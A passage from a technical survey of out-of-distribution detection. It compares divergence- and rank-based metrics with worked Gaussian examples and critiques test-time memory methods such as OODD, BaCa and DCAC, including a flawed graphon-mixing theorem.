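At d = 2, the bound limits TV to 0.93, so the overlap must be at least 7%. For small KL, it is weaker than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of up to √2. Reid and Williamson derived the tightest possible bound of this kind by relating divergences to the lowest achievable error in a classification problem.

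All these bounds guarantee a large overlap when KL is small, but the overlap can also be large when KL is large. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) bounds KL from above for a given total variation, but only if the density ratio is also bounded. OOD scores far out in the tail violate any such bound on the ratio, since almost no ID inputs score there.

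### How KL can mislead

Suppose the ID scores still follow N(0,1), while half of the OOD scores follow N(1,1), close to the ID scores, and the other half follow N(4,1), far from them. One recalibration method moves the far half to N(8,1). Another leaves the far half unchanged and moves the near half to N(2,1).

| | Before | Far half moved to 8 | Near half moved to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(OOD‖ID) (nats) | 3.7 | 15.6 | 4.7 |
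| KL(ID‖OOD) (nats) | 1.17 | 1.19 | 2.68 |
| Overlap | 40.6% | 40.5% | 21.9% |
| AUROC | 87.9% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| FPR95 | 37.5% | 37.0% | 18.5% |

The first method quadruples KL(OOD‖ID) but lowers FPR95 by only half a point, because the detector was already rejecting nearly all of the inputs whose scores changed. The second method halves FPR95 but raises KL(OOD‖ID) by only one nat. Choosing between them by KL(OOD‖ID) would therefore favor the first method, which is the worse one.

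KL(OOD‖ID) averages the log density ratio over OOD inputs. This ratio grows with the square of the distance from the ID mean, so a distant OOD input contributes far more than one at the boundary. KL(ID‖OOD) averages over ID inputs instead and ranks the two methods correctly here, but lowering the scores of some ID inputs that are already safe would inflate it in the same way. A paper that reports a KL value should therefore state the direction and show an FPR95 curve next to any rising KL curve.

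### Measuring the band around the threshold

The overlap coefficient handles this example well, but it covers the whole range of scores, including regions where nobody would put a threshold. FPR95 has the opposite problem, because it depends on a single point in the tail of the ID scores. A useful compromise is to average over a band of plausible thresholds:

1. Find the thresholds that accept 90% and 99% of the labelled ID inputs.
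2. Compute the share of OOD inputs accepted at each threshold between them, in equal steps of the ID acceptance rate.
3. Average these shares.

This band average is a rescaled part of the area under the ROC curve, known as a partial AUROC. It depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, it is 37% before recalibration, still 37% after the far half moves, and 19% after the near half moves. The limits of 90% and 99% are a choice, and someone who plans to accept 80% of ID inputs would need lower ones.

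To test whether recalibration helps the inputs that were initially ambiguous, one can also fix the inputs instead of the thresholds, by selecting the labelled inputs whose *initial* scores lie in the band and computing their AUROC before and after recalibration. If the ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with d = 2, the band contains 9% of the ID inputs and 39% of the OOD inputs. The initial AUROC on these inputs is only 66%, compared with 92% on all inputs.

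AUROC in the band can mislead when used to compare two scores. Suppose a second score is as good as the first, with d = 2, but makes its errors independently. Replacing the first score with the second raises AUROC in the band from 66% to 92%, because the second score makes its mistakes on other inputs, but overall AUROC stays at 92%. The in-band AUROC should therefore always be reported with the overall AUROC.

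### Why a new formula for the same score is not enough

The data-processing inequality limits what any transformation of a score can do. For every function g that uses only the score,

KL(g(OOD)‖g(ID)) ≤ KL(OOD‖ID)

*Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) explains that altering an object that encodes information can only lose information. *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019) notes that the inequality holds for all f-divergences. These include total variation and Jensen-Shannon, so no function of the score can reduce the overlap coefficient or the lowest possible balanced error either.

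Thresholding is an example of such a function. At d = 2 the score carries 2 nats. A threshold of 1.645 turns it into a yes-or-no decision that accepts 95% of ID and 36.1% of OOD inputs, and the KL between the decisions for the two groups is

0.361 log(0.361/0.95) + 0.639 log(0.639/0.05) = 1.28 nats

A strictly increasing function can be undone, so it leaves KL and overlap unchanged, just as it does AUROC and FPR95.

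However, a function that changes the order of the scores can raise AUROC if the original order was poor. Suppose the ID scores centre on 0, while half of the OOD scores centre on −3 and half on 3. Ranking by the score gives an AUROC of 50%, and ranking by its absolute value gives 96.7%. The KL is the same for both, so the higher AUROC comes from a better ordering and not from added information.

Improving detection beyond that kind of repair requires information that the score left out. Adding the two independent scores from the previous example increases the distance between the groups from 2 to 2.83 standard deviations. KL doubles to 4 nats, overlap falls from 31.7% to 15.7%, and FPR95 falls from 36.1% to 11.8%. A test-time method gets new information by comparing an input's features with those in the memory.

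*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) takes its extra information from the network itself. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 small grids of activations, and the network normally averages each grid to one number before computing the logits. *Catalyst* takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, caps large values, and adds up the results to get a factor γ for the input. It then multiplies the initial score by γ.

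The paper's theoretical argument for this is weak. It proves that, under certain assumptions, multiplying by γ widens the gap between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score. But setting γ to 2 for every input satisfies the same assumptions and doubles the gap without changing the order of any two scores.

The experiments are better evidence, since γ varies between inputs and the order does change. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 35.50% for energy to 24.85% with the mean and 16.59% with the maximum. The mean is already part of the feature vector, so the first drop shows that useful information is lost in computing the logits, and the second shows that more is lost in the averaging. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, energy had an FPR95 of 57.48%, and the mean did slightly better than the maximum (28.42% against 29.89%), so averaging seems to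 have lost little useful information there.

When Hassan and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against the near-OOD CIFAR-100, *Catalyst* improved only marginally on SCALE, an earlier method that rescales the features. They think this is because the features from the two datasets are too similar.

### Alternatives to AUROC and FPR95

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) objects that AUROC ignores how far apart the two groups' scores are. Two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the groups and the other leaves almost none. A small error in the threshold would matter much more for the second.

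The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is a proposed additional metric that requires scores between 0 and 1. It averages the areas under two curves, which plot the share of ID inputs scoring above t and the share of OOD inputs scoring below t for every threshold t in that range. The best possible value is 0.

The metric is simpler than it looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the area under the curve of the share above t is just the mean score. AUTC is therefore

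½ [1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)]

It measures the same gap between means that *Catalyst* uses in its argument, and it has the same weakness. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that it changes when the scores are transformed.

In their own experiment, AUTC and AUROC ranked two CIFAR-10 detectors in opposite orders on Tiny ImageNet. The detectors were ODIN, which adjusts the softmax temperature and perturbs the input, and SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. SNGP had the better AUTC, at 26.42% against 33.57%. But ODIN had the better AUROC, at 99.11% against 97.38%, and at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it accepted only 4.30% of the OOD inputs, while SNGP accepted 14.11%.

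It is still reasonable to worry about sensitive thresholds, but a gap measured in score units matters mainly when the threshold is a fixed number and the scores later drift. A threshold set at a percentile of the ID scores moves with any increasing transformation of the scores.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that papers differ in which group they count as positive, so two papers can report different quantities under the name FPR95. Under the other convention, the threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it also rejects. For the mixture in the table above, before either half moves, that gives 61% instead of 37.5%.

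Another common metric is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set, so AUPR values from test sets with different ratios aren't comparable.

None of these metrics measures whether the system names known species correctly, which a deployed system must also do. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) criticises AUROC and AUPR for ignoring the classifier's errors on ID inputs. In its synthetic example, the method that separates ID from OOD inputs as well as possible has the highest AUROC but is not the best at deciding which predictions to keep. A detector that rejects unknown moths perfectly may be poor at rejecting known moths that the classifier has misnamed.

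### Estimating overlap from samples

The formulas above use exact densities, but in practice we have only two lists of scores. The sorted lists are enough to compute AUROC, FPR95, the band average and the largest gap D between the cumulative curves. KL, Jensen-Shannon and the overlap coefficient normally require estimating the densities first.

The simplest estimate is a histogram. It divides the range of scores into bins and replaces the integrals with sums over the bins. For KL this gives

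KL(OOD‖ID) ≈ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of ID and OOD scores in bin i. If a bin contains OOD scores but no ID scores, the estimate is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but then the result depends on the constant. Suppose there are 1,000 ID scores, and 30% of the OOD scores fall in a bin with no ID scores. Adding 1 to the empty count makes that bin contribute about 1.7 nats. Adding 0.01 makes it contribute 3.1 nats. The bin adds almost nothing to the overlap coefficient in either case.

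This affects the earlier example badly, because the density of N(0,1) at a score of 8 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no realistic sample of ID scores would include a score that high. We can compute the value of 15.6 nats only because we know the distribution's formula. With real data, the choice of constant would largely determine the estimate.

The number of bins also affects the estimate. Wide bins hide differences between the groups, because binning is a function of the score and so cannot increase the divergence. With narrow bins, random differences between the counts look like real separation. If 100 ID and 100 OOD scores from the *same* distribution are sorted into 50 equally likely bins, the estimated overlap averages only about 60% instead of the correct 100%. That is roughly the true overlap for d = 1. With 10,000 scores in each group and 10 bins, the estimate averages about 98%.

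A kernel density estimate replaces each score with a small smooth bump and averages the bumps. With normal bumps the density is never exactly zero, so KL stays finite, but the width h of the bumps now controls the tails. If the highest ID score is 3.2, an OOD score of 8 lies 4.8 away from it. The logarithm of that ID score's bump is lower at 8 than at its peak by

4.8² / (2h²)

which is 128 nats for h = 0.3 and 32 nats for h = 0.6. Smoothing also widens both distributions. With d = 2 and h = 0.5, the overlap of the smoothed densities is 37.1% instead of 31.7%, however many samples there are.

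Measures that use only the order of the scores are therefore the best choice. Anyone who still reports KL should repeat the calculation with several bin counts or bump widths and give the range of results.

All of these comparisons also require true ID and OOD labels for the test inputs, and pseudo-labels cannot replace them. If the pseudo-labels come from a threshold on the initial score, the two groups' initial scores never overlap, and their AUROC is 100% by construction. A recalibrated score cannot do better against the same pseudo-labels, even if it corrects real mistakes. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) addresses how to compare detectors without labels.

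### KL as a weight between two scores

KL can also be part of the detector itself. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD* (unrelated to the graph method *GOOD-D*), steer an image generator towards pictures that the classifier finds unfamiliar, and fine-tune the classifier on these synthetic outliers. At test time they combine the energy with the nearest-neighbour distance D(x):

S(x) = w · D(x) + (1 − w) · Ê(x)

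Here Ê(x) is the energy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight w is the same for every input in the test set:

w = 1 − exp(−a · KL(q_test‖q_ID))

where q_test is the distribution of nearest-neighbour distances in the test set, q_ID is their distribution in held-out ID data, and a is a positive constant. If the distances in the test set look like those of ID data, KL is near zero and the score relies on energy. If they look very different, w approaches 1 and the distance dominates.

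With a hundred ImageNet classes as the ID data, switching from energy alone to the combined score on the same fine-tuned classifier lowered average FPR95 from 30.82% to 17.70% and raised AUROC from 92.81% to 96.28%. This gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the distance contains information that the energy does not. It is less clear how much the KL weighting contributed, because the comparison did not include a version with a fixed weight, such as one half.

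The weight also depends on what fraction of the test inputs are OOD. Suppose the distances follow N(0,1) for ID inputs and N(2,1) for OOD inputs, and a = 1. If half of the test inputs are OOD, KL(q_test‖q_ID) is 0.66 nats and w is 0.48. If a tenth are OOD, KL is 0.06 nats and w is 0.06. The distance separates the two groups equally well in both cases, but it gets very little weight when OOD inputs are rare. The weight would also rise if a new camera shifted the features of known moths, even if the test set contained no unknown species.

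The paper describes the calculation in two ways. The main text compares the whole test set with ID data, which requires no labels. The appendix calculates the KL divergence between ID and OOD scores for each type of score, to find which type separates them better. The appendix version is closer to what the weight should measure, but it requires knowing which test inputs are OOD, information a deployed detector does not have.

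## Choosing which test samples to store

A memory of earlier test samples can supply information that the initial score lacks, but the detector has to choose the entries without labels. It typically does so after every batch:

1. The frozen model computes the features and the initial score of each input in the batch.
2. The detector gives each input an ID or OOD pseudo-label, usually by comparing its score with a threshold.
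3. A selection rule picks some inputs from one or both groups.
4. The detector stores their features, sometimes with other data such as their class probabilities.
5. If the memory is full, the detector evicts existing entries to make room.

Methods differ at every step. In step 2, OODD ranks inputs by score instead of using a threshold. Its memory of test samples is meant only for OOD inputs, and its ID entries come from the training set. BaCa keeps a memory for each group. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects images by the classifier's uncertainty and keeps a separate store for each known class. It also stores an image before recalibrating that image's score, so the image is compared with a memory that already includes it.

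### Splitting a batch by pseudo-label

In the earlier example of two normal distributions, with ID scores centred on 0 and OOD scores on 2, the usual threshold of 1.645 puts 5% of ID inputs and 64% of OOD inputs in the OOD group. If the stream contains equal numbers of each, 7% of the inputs in the OOD group are actually ID, and 28% of those in the ID group are actually OOD.

When OOD inputs are rare, the OOD group can consist mostly of ID inputs. With 10,000 ID and 100 OOD inputs, the OOD group contains 500 ID inputs and 64 OOD ones, so its contamination is 89%. The ID group's contamination is 0.4%.

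Hou and colleagues split each batch by the initial score but do not state the threshold. Their test sets contain equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs, which makes the split much easier than in a stream with few OOD inputs.

### Confident or ambiguous samples

The selection rule has to balance reliability against relevance. The table gives the probability that an input with a given score is OOD, for the same two normal distributions.

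| Initial score | Equal numbers of ID and OOD | 100 ID inputs for each OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 35.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 80.1% |

If an input has a score of 4, its OOD pseudo-label is probably correct, but the detector would have rejected it and most inputs like it anyway. Recalibration should help with inputs that have a score of 1, but in a balanced stream their pseudo-labels are no more likely to be right than wrong.

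Confident samples can still help with ambiguous ones if their features are similar. Suppose an unknown moth species usually looks like a known one, but a few photographs show its unusual underside and receive high scores. If the encoder maps all photographs of the species to nearby features, storing the few clear ones will help identify the rest. If the only high-scoring inputs are beetles, storing them will do little to help identify the moths.

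### OODD keeps the most OOD-like features

OODD stores presumed OOD features in a priority queue, a list sorted by score that gives quick access to the front entry, here the least OOD-like one. The queue accepts any new feature until it is full. After that, a new input replaces the front entry only if its initial score is more OOD-like.

The initial score used to choose which test samples to store is a nearest-neighbour similarity to stored training features. Yang and colleagues take four random crops of each training image and keep the one the classifier is most confident about. They then keep the half of these crops with the highest confidence in each class.

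Over time, the rule fills the queue with inputs farther from the ID/OOD boundary. With a queue of 100 entries and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs drawn from the two normal distributions, the lowest score in the queue is about 3.3 after 1,000 inputs of each kind and about 4.3 after 10,000 of each. The pseudo-labels become very reliable, but the stored inputs become increasingly extreme.

### DCAC keeps uncertain samples for each class

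DCAC takes nearly the opposite approach. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities:

H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x)

An image enters the memory if its entropy exceeds the 95th percentile of the entropies of the ID training images. The detector stores the image's features and probabilities in the cache of its predicted class.

The reasoning is that some OOD images receive confident predictions and look in-distribution (ID) by their own scores, while similar OOD images receive uncertain predictions. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing average similarities among images with the same predicted class. With both a ResNet-50 and CLIP, uncertain OOD images were more similar on average to confident OOD images than to ID images. Wu and colleagues suggest that networks often learn the backgrounds that go with a class, so OOD images with the same background get the same prediction.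 Because these results are averages, the pattern may not hold for every class.

Entropy is also high near the boundaries between known classes, which may not coincide with the ID/OOD boundary. The worn moth from the first section, with logits 10, 10 and 0, belongs to a known species but has an entropy of 0.69 nats. An unknown moth with logits 10, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 0.001 nats. DCAC would probably store the known moth as an OOD sample and leave out the unknown one.

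The threshold does not prevent this. It is set so that 5% of the training images lie above it, and the share is usually higher for new ID images, because a classifier's predictions tend to be less confident on images it was not trained on. In a stream of 10,000 ID and 100 OOD images, roughly 500 or more ID images would qualify for storage.

### Which side of each group does BaCa store?

Hou and colleagues want the memory to describe the boundary. They write that the OOD dictionary receives the OOD samples most similar to ID ones, and the ID dictionary receives the ID samples most similar to OOD ones. But their stated admission rule for the OOD queue doesn't match this description. The front of the queue holds the entry closest to the boundary, and a candidate enters only if its OOD score is *higher* than that entry's.

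Suppose the OOD queue is full, with scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and two candidates arrive with scores of 0.55 and 0.95. The stated rule rejects 0.55, which is closer to the boundary, and replaces 0.60 with 0.95. A rule that kept the samples closest to the boundary would replace 0.90 with 0.55 and reject 0.95. BaCa's ID queue uses the same mechanism, so it also moves away from the boundary under the stated rule.

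The mismatch may come from a difference in sign. Yang and colleagues describe OODD in similar words, as storing the lower tail of the OOD scores. In their convention, a lower score means more OOD-like, so the lower tail is the side away from the boundary, which matches their rule. In BaCa, a higher score means more OOD-like, so the lower tail is the side near the boundary.

It is unclear from the paper alone which version produced the published results. The two versions behave very differently, so anyone building on BaCa should check the direction of the comparison in the code they run.

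As the stream grows, the entries in a true boundary-side queue would cluster ever closer to the threshold that splits the batch. With the two normal distributions, equal numbers of each group and a split at 1, about half of the entries in each queue would eventually have the wrong pseudo-label. The ID and OOD dictionaries would then contain nearly the same kind of input, so the stated rule is probably the safer choice, even though it contradicts the paper's aim.

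### Hard samples among the reliable ones

*Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for a related task, detecting AI-generated images. The method updates the detector's weights and keeps no OOD memory, but its selection rule could also choose samples for one.

The rule first keeps only test images with low entropy, whose "real" or "generated" pseudo-labels are likely to be right. It then takes every image from the smaller pseudo-label group and an equal number from the larger one, choosing those with the highest entropy. After the detector trains on these images, the method raises the entropy limit and repeats the process. If either group is empty, the method skips the round.

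Balancing the groups partly removes the preference for hard images. If 30 generated and 200 real images pass the entropy limit, the rule selects all 30 generated images, easy or hard, and can favor hard ones only among the real images. A memory balanced this way would store samples from the rarer group, usually the OOD one, without favoring ambiguous ones.

Zhang and colleagues' full method raised average accuracy across 17 image generators from 81.6% to 93.0%, with real and generated images weighted equally. The method also combines predictions from several image resolutions, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the selection rule.

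### Synthetic graphs in BaCa

BaCa also generates artificial entries from the test graphs and adds them to its dictionaries. This is attractive because the graph benchmarks are small. PTC-MR, for example, has 344 molecules, and its test set contains only a tenth of them, along with an equal number of OOD molecules.

The artificial graphs come from graphons. A graphon is a symmetric function W(x, y) that gives the probability of an edge between nodes at positions x and y, where positions run from 0 to 1. To generate a graph, one draws a random position for each node, then connects each pair with probability W(x, y).

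The true graphon of a real graph is unknown, so BaCa approximates it with an N × N matrix of edge probabilities. Hou and colleagues estimate this matrix by a method that discards the small singular values of the graph's adjacency matrix as noise. They then mix two graphons from the same pseudo-label group:

W_s = λW_i + (1 − λ)W_j

In the main experiments, λ is a random number between 0.01 and 1. For example, if two nodes have an edge probability of 0.8 in one graphon and 0.2 in the other, λ = 0.5 gives them a probability of 0.5.

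Graphs sampled directly from W_s would all have about N nodes. BaCa therefore picks a random size r between 2 and N and samples from an r × r version of the matrix. The encoder turns the resulting graphs into feature vectors, which are then candidates for the queues.

A graphon is a crude model of a molecule. It draws every edge independently, so a sampled graph can fall into separate pieces or give an atom more bonds than is chemically possible. It also generates no node features, such as the type of each atom.

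### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Hou and colleagues support the mixing with a theorem which, in their reading, shows that mixed graphs keep the characteristic structure of their group. It concerns the homomorphism density t(F, W), the probability that randomly placed nodes have all the edges of a small pattern F, such as a triangle:

t(F, W) = ∫ ∏_{(i,j)∈E(F)} W(x_i, x_j) dx₁ … dx_k

Here E(F) is the set of edges in F, and k is its number of nodes. The distance between two graphons is the cut norm of their difference:

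δ = sup_{S,T} |∫_{S×T} (W_G(x, y) − W_H(x, y)) dx dy|

where S and T are any two sets of positions. For a mixture W_s = λW_G + (1 − λ)W_H and a pattern T_G typical of W_G, the theorem states that

|t(T_G, W_s) − t(T_G, W_G)| ≤ (1 − λ) · δ

The proof gives a weaker bound. It relies on the counting lemma, a standard result that multiplies the distance by e(F), the number of edges in the pattern:

|t(T_G, W_s) − t(T_G, W_G)| ≤ (1 − λ) · e(T_G) · δ

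Hou and colleagues then drop this factor by "absorbing" it into the definition of the pattern, or by considering patterns of constant size. But the inequality can fail without the factor, even when it is constant. For example, if every edge has probability 0.9 in W_G and 0.7 in W_H, and λ = 0.5, the density of triangles is 0.9³ = 0.729 in W_G and 0.8³ = 0.512 in the mixture, a difference of 0.217. The theorem as stated allows a difference of at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With the factor of 3 for a triangle's three edges, the bound is 0.3, and the inequality holds.

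For sparse graphs such as molecules, even the stronger bound is very loose. With edge probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the triangle density of W_G is 0.001, but the bound allows the mixture's density to differ from that by 0.025. The mixture could have no triangles, or 26 times as many as W_G, and still satisfy the bound.

The proof also doesn't use the assumption that both graphons come from the same group. The bound holds for a mixture of an ID and an OOD graphon too, so it cannot show that mixing within a group preserves what makes the group ID or OOD.

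### Does mixing within a group fill the gap?

Hou and colleagues claim that the mixed graphs populate sparse regions near the ID/OOD boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that graphs differ only in their share of possible edges, which is between 0.1 and 0.2 for ID graphs and between 0.4 and 0.5 for OOD graphs. Mixing two graphons from the same group gives a share within that group's range, so it can't reach 0.3, the middle of the gap. Mixing an ID graphon with an OOD one could, but the result would have no obvious label.

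If the OOD graphs lie on both sides of the ID graphs, mixing OOD graphs with each other can produce graphs that fall among the ID graphs. For example, with OOD shares of 0.1 and 0.5 and ID shares around 0.3, an even mixture of one OOD graphon from each side looks like an ID graph but enters the OOD dictionary. Mixing an ID graph that has an OOD pseudo-label with real OOD graphs also produces intermediate graphs. In both cases, the mixed graphs reach the boundary, but their labels are doubtful.

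These examples describe the graphons, and the encoder might still map a mixed graph to features between the two groups, but the construction doesn't ensure this. The paper is also inconsistent about what it mixes, since the method and the theorem use mixing within each group, while the discussion of λ refers to mixing between the ID and OOD groups.

No experiment removes mixing to isolate its effect. The closest test compares five narrow ranges of λ on five pairs of datasets, and the choice of range never changed AUROC by more than 0.51 points. Values of λ near 0 or 1, which leave one graphon almost unmixed, did about as well as values near 0.5. Any benefit of the synthetic graphs may therefore come from resampling the test graphs rather than from mixing them.

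All five narrow ranges did worse than the full range from 0.01 to 1 did in the main results. On one pair of molecule datasets, ClinTox and LIPO, the best narrow range reached an AUROC of 80.13%, against 82.57% in the main results. This is odd because the full range is the narrow ranges combined, so some other setting probably differed between the experiments.

Graphons also don't help when the two groups have the same structure. BaCa did relatively poorly on two film-collaboration datasets from the same source, where the graphs have similar star and mesh shapes. Hou and colleagues suggest that mixing node features as well might help.

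### Evicting old entries

Once a memory is full, its eviction rule determines how quickly it adapts to new kinds of OOD input. A priority queue can keep an extreme entry indefinitely, even after inputs of that kind have stopped arriving.

Yang and colleagues tested OODD on a CIFAR-100 model with three OOD datasets that arrived one after another. FPR95 for textures was 35.33% when they came first and 45.42% when they came last, compared with 53.56% without OODD. FPR95 for house numbers was also lowest when they came first, at 8.12%, and rose to 18.68% when they came last. Yang and colleagues present the larger gains for earlier datasets as a sign that the method works. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation, that entries from earlier datasets take up places that later ones need.

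DCAC instead evicts the oldest entry in the class. Wu and colleagues compared this with replacing the entry of highest or lowest entropy while four OOD datasets arrived in turn. Evicting the oldest worked best, since both alternatives left some entries in place for a long time. However, it can also discard samples of something that will appear again. If an unknown moth appears every June, a frequently updated cache will have lost it by the following year.

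Separate caches for each class also limit the damage from a sudden change in the OOD images. Wu and colleagues compared DCAC with a single cache of the same total capacity, 20,000 entries. Landscapes filled much of the single cache and were of little use once the incoming OOD images switched to plants and animals. With DCAC, most landscapes went into the caches of a few scenery-related classes, each limited to 20 entries, and detection was consistently better than with the single cache.

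### Starting the memory

A memory that starts empty is little help at first, and its first entries may be almost random. A queue of 2,048 entries, the length OODD uses for ImageNet-200, stores the first 2,048 inputs whatever their scores. If one input in a hundred is OOD, only about 20 of those entries belong in the queue.

Yang and colleagues tried three sources of starting entries:

- random crops of ID training images about which the classifier has low confidence
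- OOD images from a different source than the test data
- a small number of images from the same distribution as the OOD test data

OODD uses some of these outliers to fill the queue and keeps others in a separate memory bank, which steadies the scores while the queue changes. To test how the queue's starting contents affect early scores, Yang and colleagues mixed 10,000 ID images from ImageNet-200 with 100 OOD images and measured AUROC after each of the first ten batches of 512, repeating the test five times. Those ten batches contain only about 50 OOD images. AUROC fluctuated more when the queue started empty, and the random crops gave the steadiest results. The differences were small after several batches.

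Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DCAC with 800 starting entries, using a CLIP model and a softmax score. The table gives FPR95, in percent, over the whole test.

| Starting entries | OODD, ImageNet-200, near-OOD | OODD, ImageNet-200, far-OOD | DCAC, ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.85 | 21.47 | 24.25 |
| Crops of ID training images | 53.70 | 20.89 | 25.76 |
| OOD images from another source | 53.84 | 21.17 | 24.73 |
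| Images from the test OOD distribution | 48.64 | 16.83 | 21.53 |

Images from the test distribution clearly help, but a deployed system rarely has them in advance. The other sources barely matter for OODD. For DCAC, they make the final result slightly worse than starting with an empty cache, although the empty cache was the least stable in the first ten batches. Wu and colleagues think the crops can put ID samples in the cache. These samples may stay there for a long time, because a cache evicts nothing until its class has produced more than 20 uncertain images.

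Another experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this caution. On ImageNet-200, using a memory bank of cropped images without a queue of test samples raised far-OOD FPR95 from 30.35% to 37.09%, while using the queue without the bank lowered it to 21.47%. Crops may help steady the first few batches, but they are a poor substitute for real test samples.

### How large the memory should be

OODD uses a queue of 128 entries for CIFAR-10, 512 for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for the two ImageNet datasets. On ImageNet-200, Yang and colleagues found that queue length made little difference within a broad range, but detection worsened when the queue became very long because it collected more ID samples.

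A calculation with the two normal distributions shows why. The table gives the results for a queue that starts empty and then receives 10,000 ID and 100 OOD inputs.

| Queue length | Lowest stored score | OOD entries | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 7 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 32 | 68% |
| 512 | 1.7 | 62 | 88% |
| 2,048 | 0.9 | 87 | 96% |

A longer queue adds ambiguous samples near the boundary to the confident ones far from it, but it also lets in more ID inputs. No selection rule can avoid this entirely, because a full queue of 2,048 entries can be at most 5% OOD if only 100 OOD inputs have arrived.

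The right queue length depends on how many OOD inputs the detector is likely to receive. If the stream had 10,000 OOD inputs instead of 100, contamination in the queue of 2,048 would be only about 1%. A length that works on a balanced benchmark may be far too long for a forest camera that rarely records an unknown species.

DCAC limits how many entries it stores for each class, and Wu and colleagues found that most limits from 1 to 30 improved on the uncorrected score. Memory and speed are not much of a constraint. With 20 entries for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, DCAC added 134 MB of memory to a CLIP model and slowed it from 523 to 511 images per second.

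## Recalibrating a score with the stored samples

Once the memory holds some test samples, the detector uses them to compute a better score for the next input. The simplest methods measure how similar the input is to the stored samples. Others fit a regression or train part of the model.

### OODD: similarity to two memories

OODD computes the cosine similarity between each input and every entry in its two memories, one of ID training features and one of presumed OOD features. Let c_ID(x) be the similarity to the k-th most similar ID entry, and c_OOD(x) the similarity to the k̂-th most similar OOD entry. With the sign converted, the score that Yang and colleagues use is

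S(x) = c_OOD(x) − c_ID(x)

The initial score is −c_ID(x), and recalibration adds one term to it. Suppose four photographs all have an ID similarity of 0.70. Their initial scores are all −0.70, so any difference in their recalibrated scores must come from the OOD memory.

| Photograph | ID similarity | OOD similarity | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown moth that resembles stored OOD entries | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
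| Ordinary known moth | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Unknown moth of a new kind | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Known moth that resembles a wrongly stored one | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of −0.10, the detector now classifies the first two photographs correctly. It misses the third because the memory contains nothing like it, and it rejects the fourth because of an earlier mistake. AUROC, with ties counted as half, rises from 50% to 100% on the first two photographs but falls from 50% to 37.5% on all four. Whether recalibration helps therefore depends on how often each case occurs in the stream.

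The example uses k̂ = 1. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues set k̂ to 5, so one wrongly stored photograph cannot cause a rejection by itself. But this setting also means that an unknown species that looks like nothing else in the memory has little effect on the scores until the memory holds five photographs of it.

The rank k for the ID memory is 5 for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for the ImageNet datasets. Yang and colleagues chose these values using validation images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O. Different images from both collections also appear in the tests, so k was tuned on some of the same kinds of OOD data that the method was tested on.

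Subtracting the two similarities has some theoretical support. The best possible ranking comes from the logarithm of the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. If both densities fall off exponentially, and at the same rate, as similarity to the stored entries decreases, this logarithm is proportional to c_OOD − c_ID, up to an additive constant. Real features may not satisfy either condition.

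The ID memory accounts for most of the storage and computation. For ImageNet-1K, it holds half of the 1.28 million training images as vectors of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, it takes up 5.2 GB, and each new input requires 1.3 billion multiplications. The OOD memory takes up only 18 MB and requires 4.5 million multiplications per input.

OODD took 10.13 seconds to score the ImageNet-200 features, compared with 30.17 seconds for ordinary nearest-neighbour distance and 1.45 seconds for a score based on the largest logit. The change from distance to cosine may explain only part of the threefold speed-up over nearest-neighbour distance mentioned in the first section, because OODD also searches half as many training features and uses a different, GPU-based implementation.

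Yang and colleagues also combined the OOD memory with logit-based initial scores, but these gained less. Any such combination must account for the difference in scale. The energies of the two photographs in the first section differed by about 4, whereas two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so the energy would largely determine a simple sum.

### BaCa: learned attention over two memories

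OODD uses one similarity from each memory. BaCa looks at several entries and learns how much each should count. For a test graph with feature vector q, it selects the m most similar entries from a dictionary and makes them the rows of a matrix M. It then applies attention, a standard neural network operation with three learned matrices:

Q = qW_Q, K = MW_K, V = MW_V

a = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the number of features. The query Q represents the test graph, and each row of K, called a key, represents a stored entry. The softmax turns the query's match with each key into weights that sum to one. The output a is the weighted average of the rows of V, the values.

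Doing this for both dictionaries gives a_ID and a_OOD. Hou and colleagues combine them with the initial score S_pre:

S_attn = a_OOD − a_ID

S = S_pre + β · S_attn

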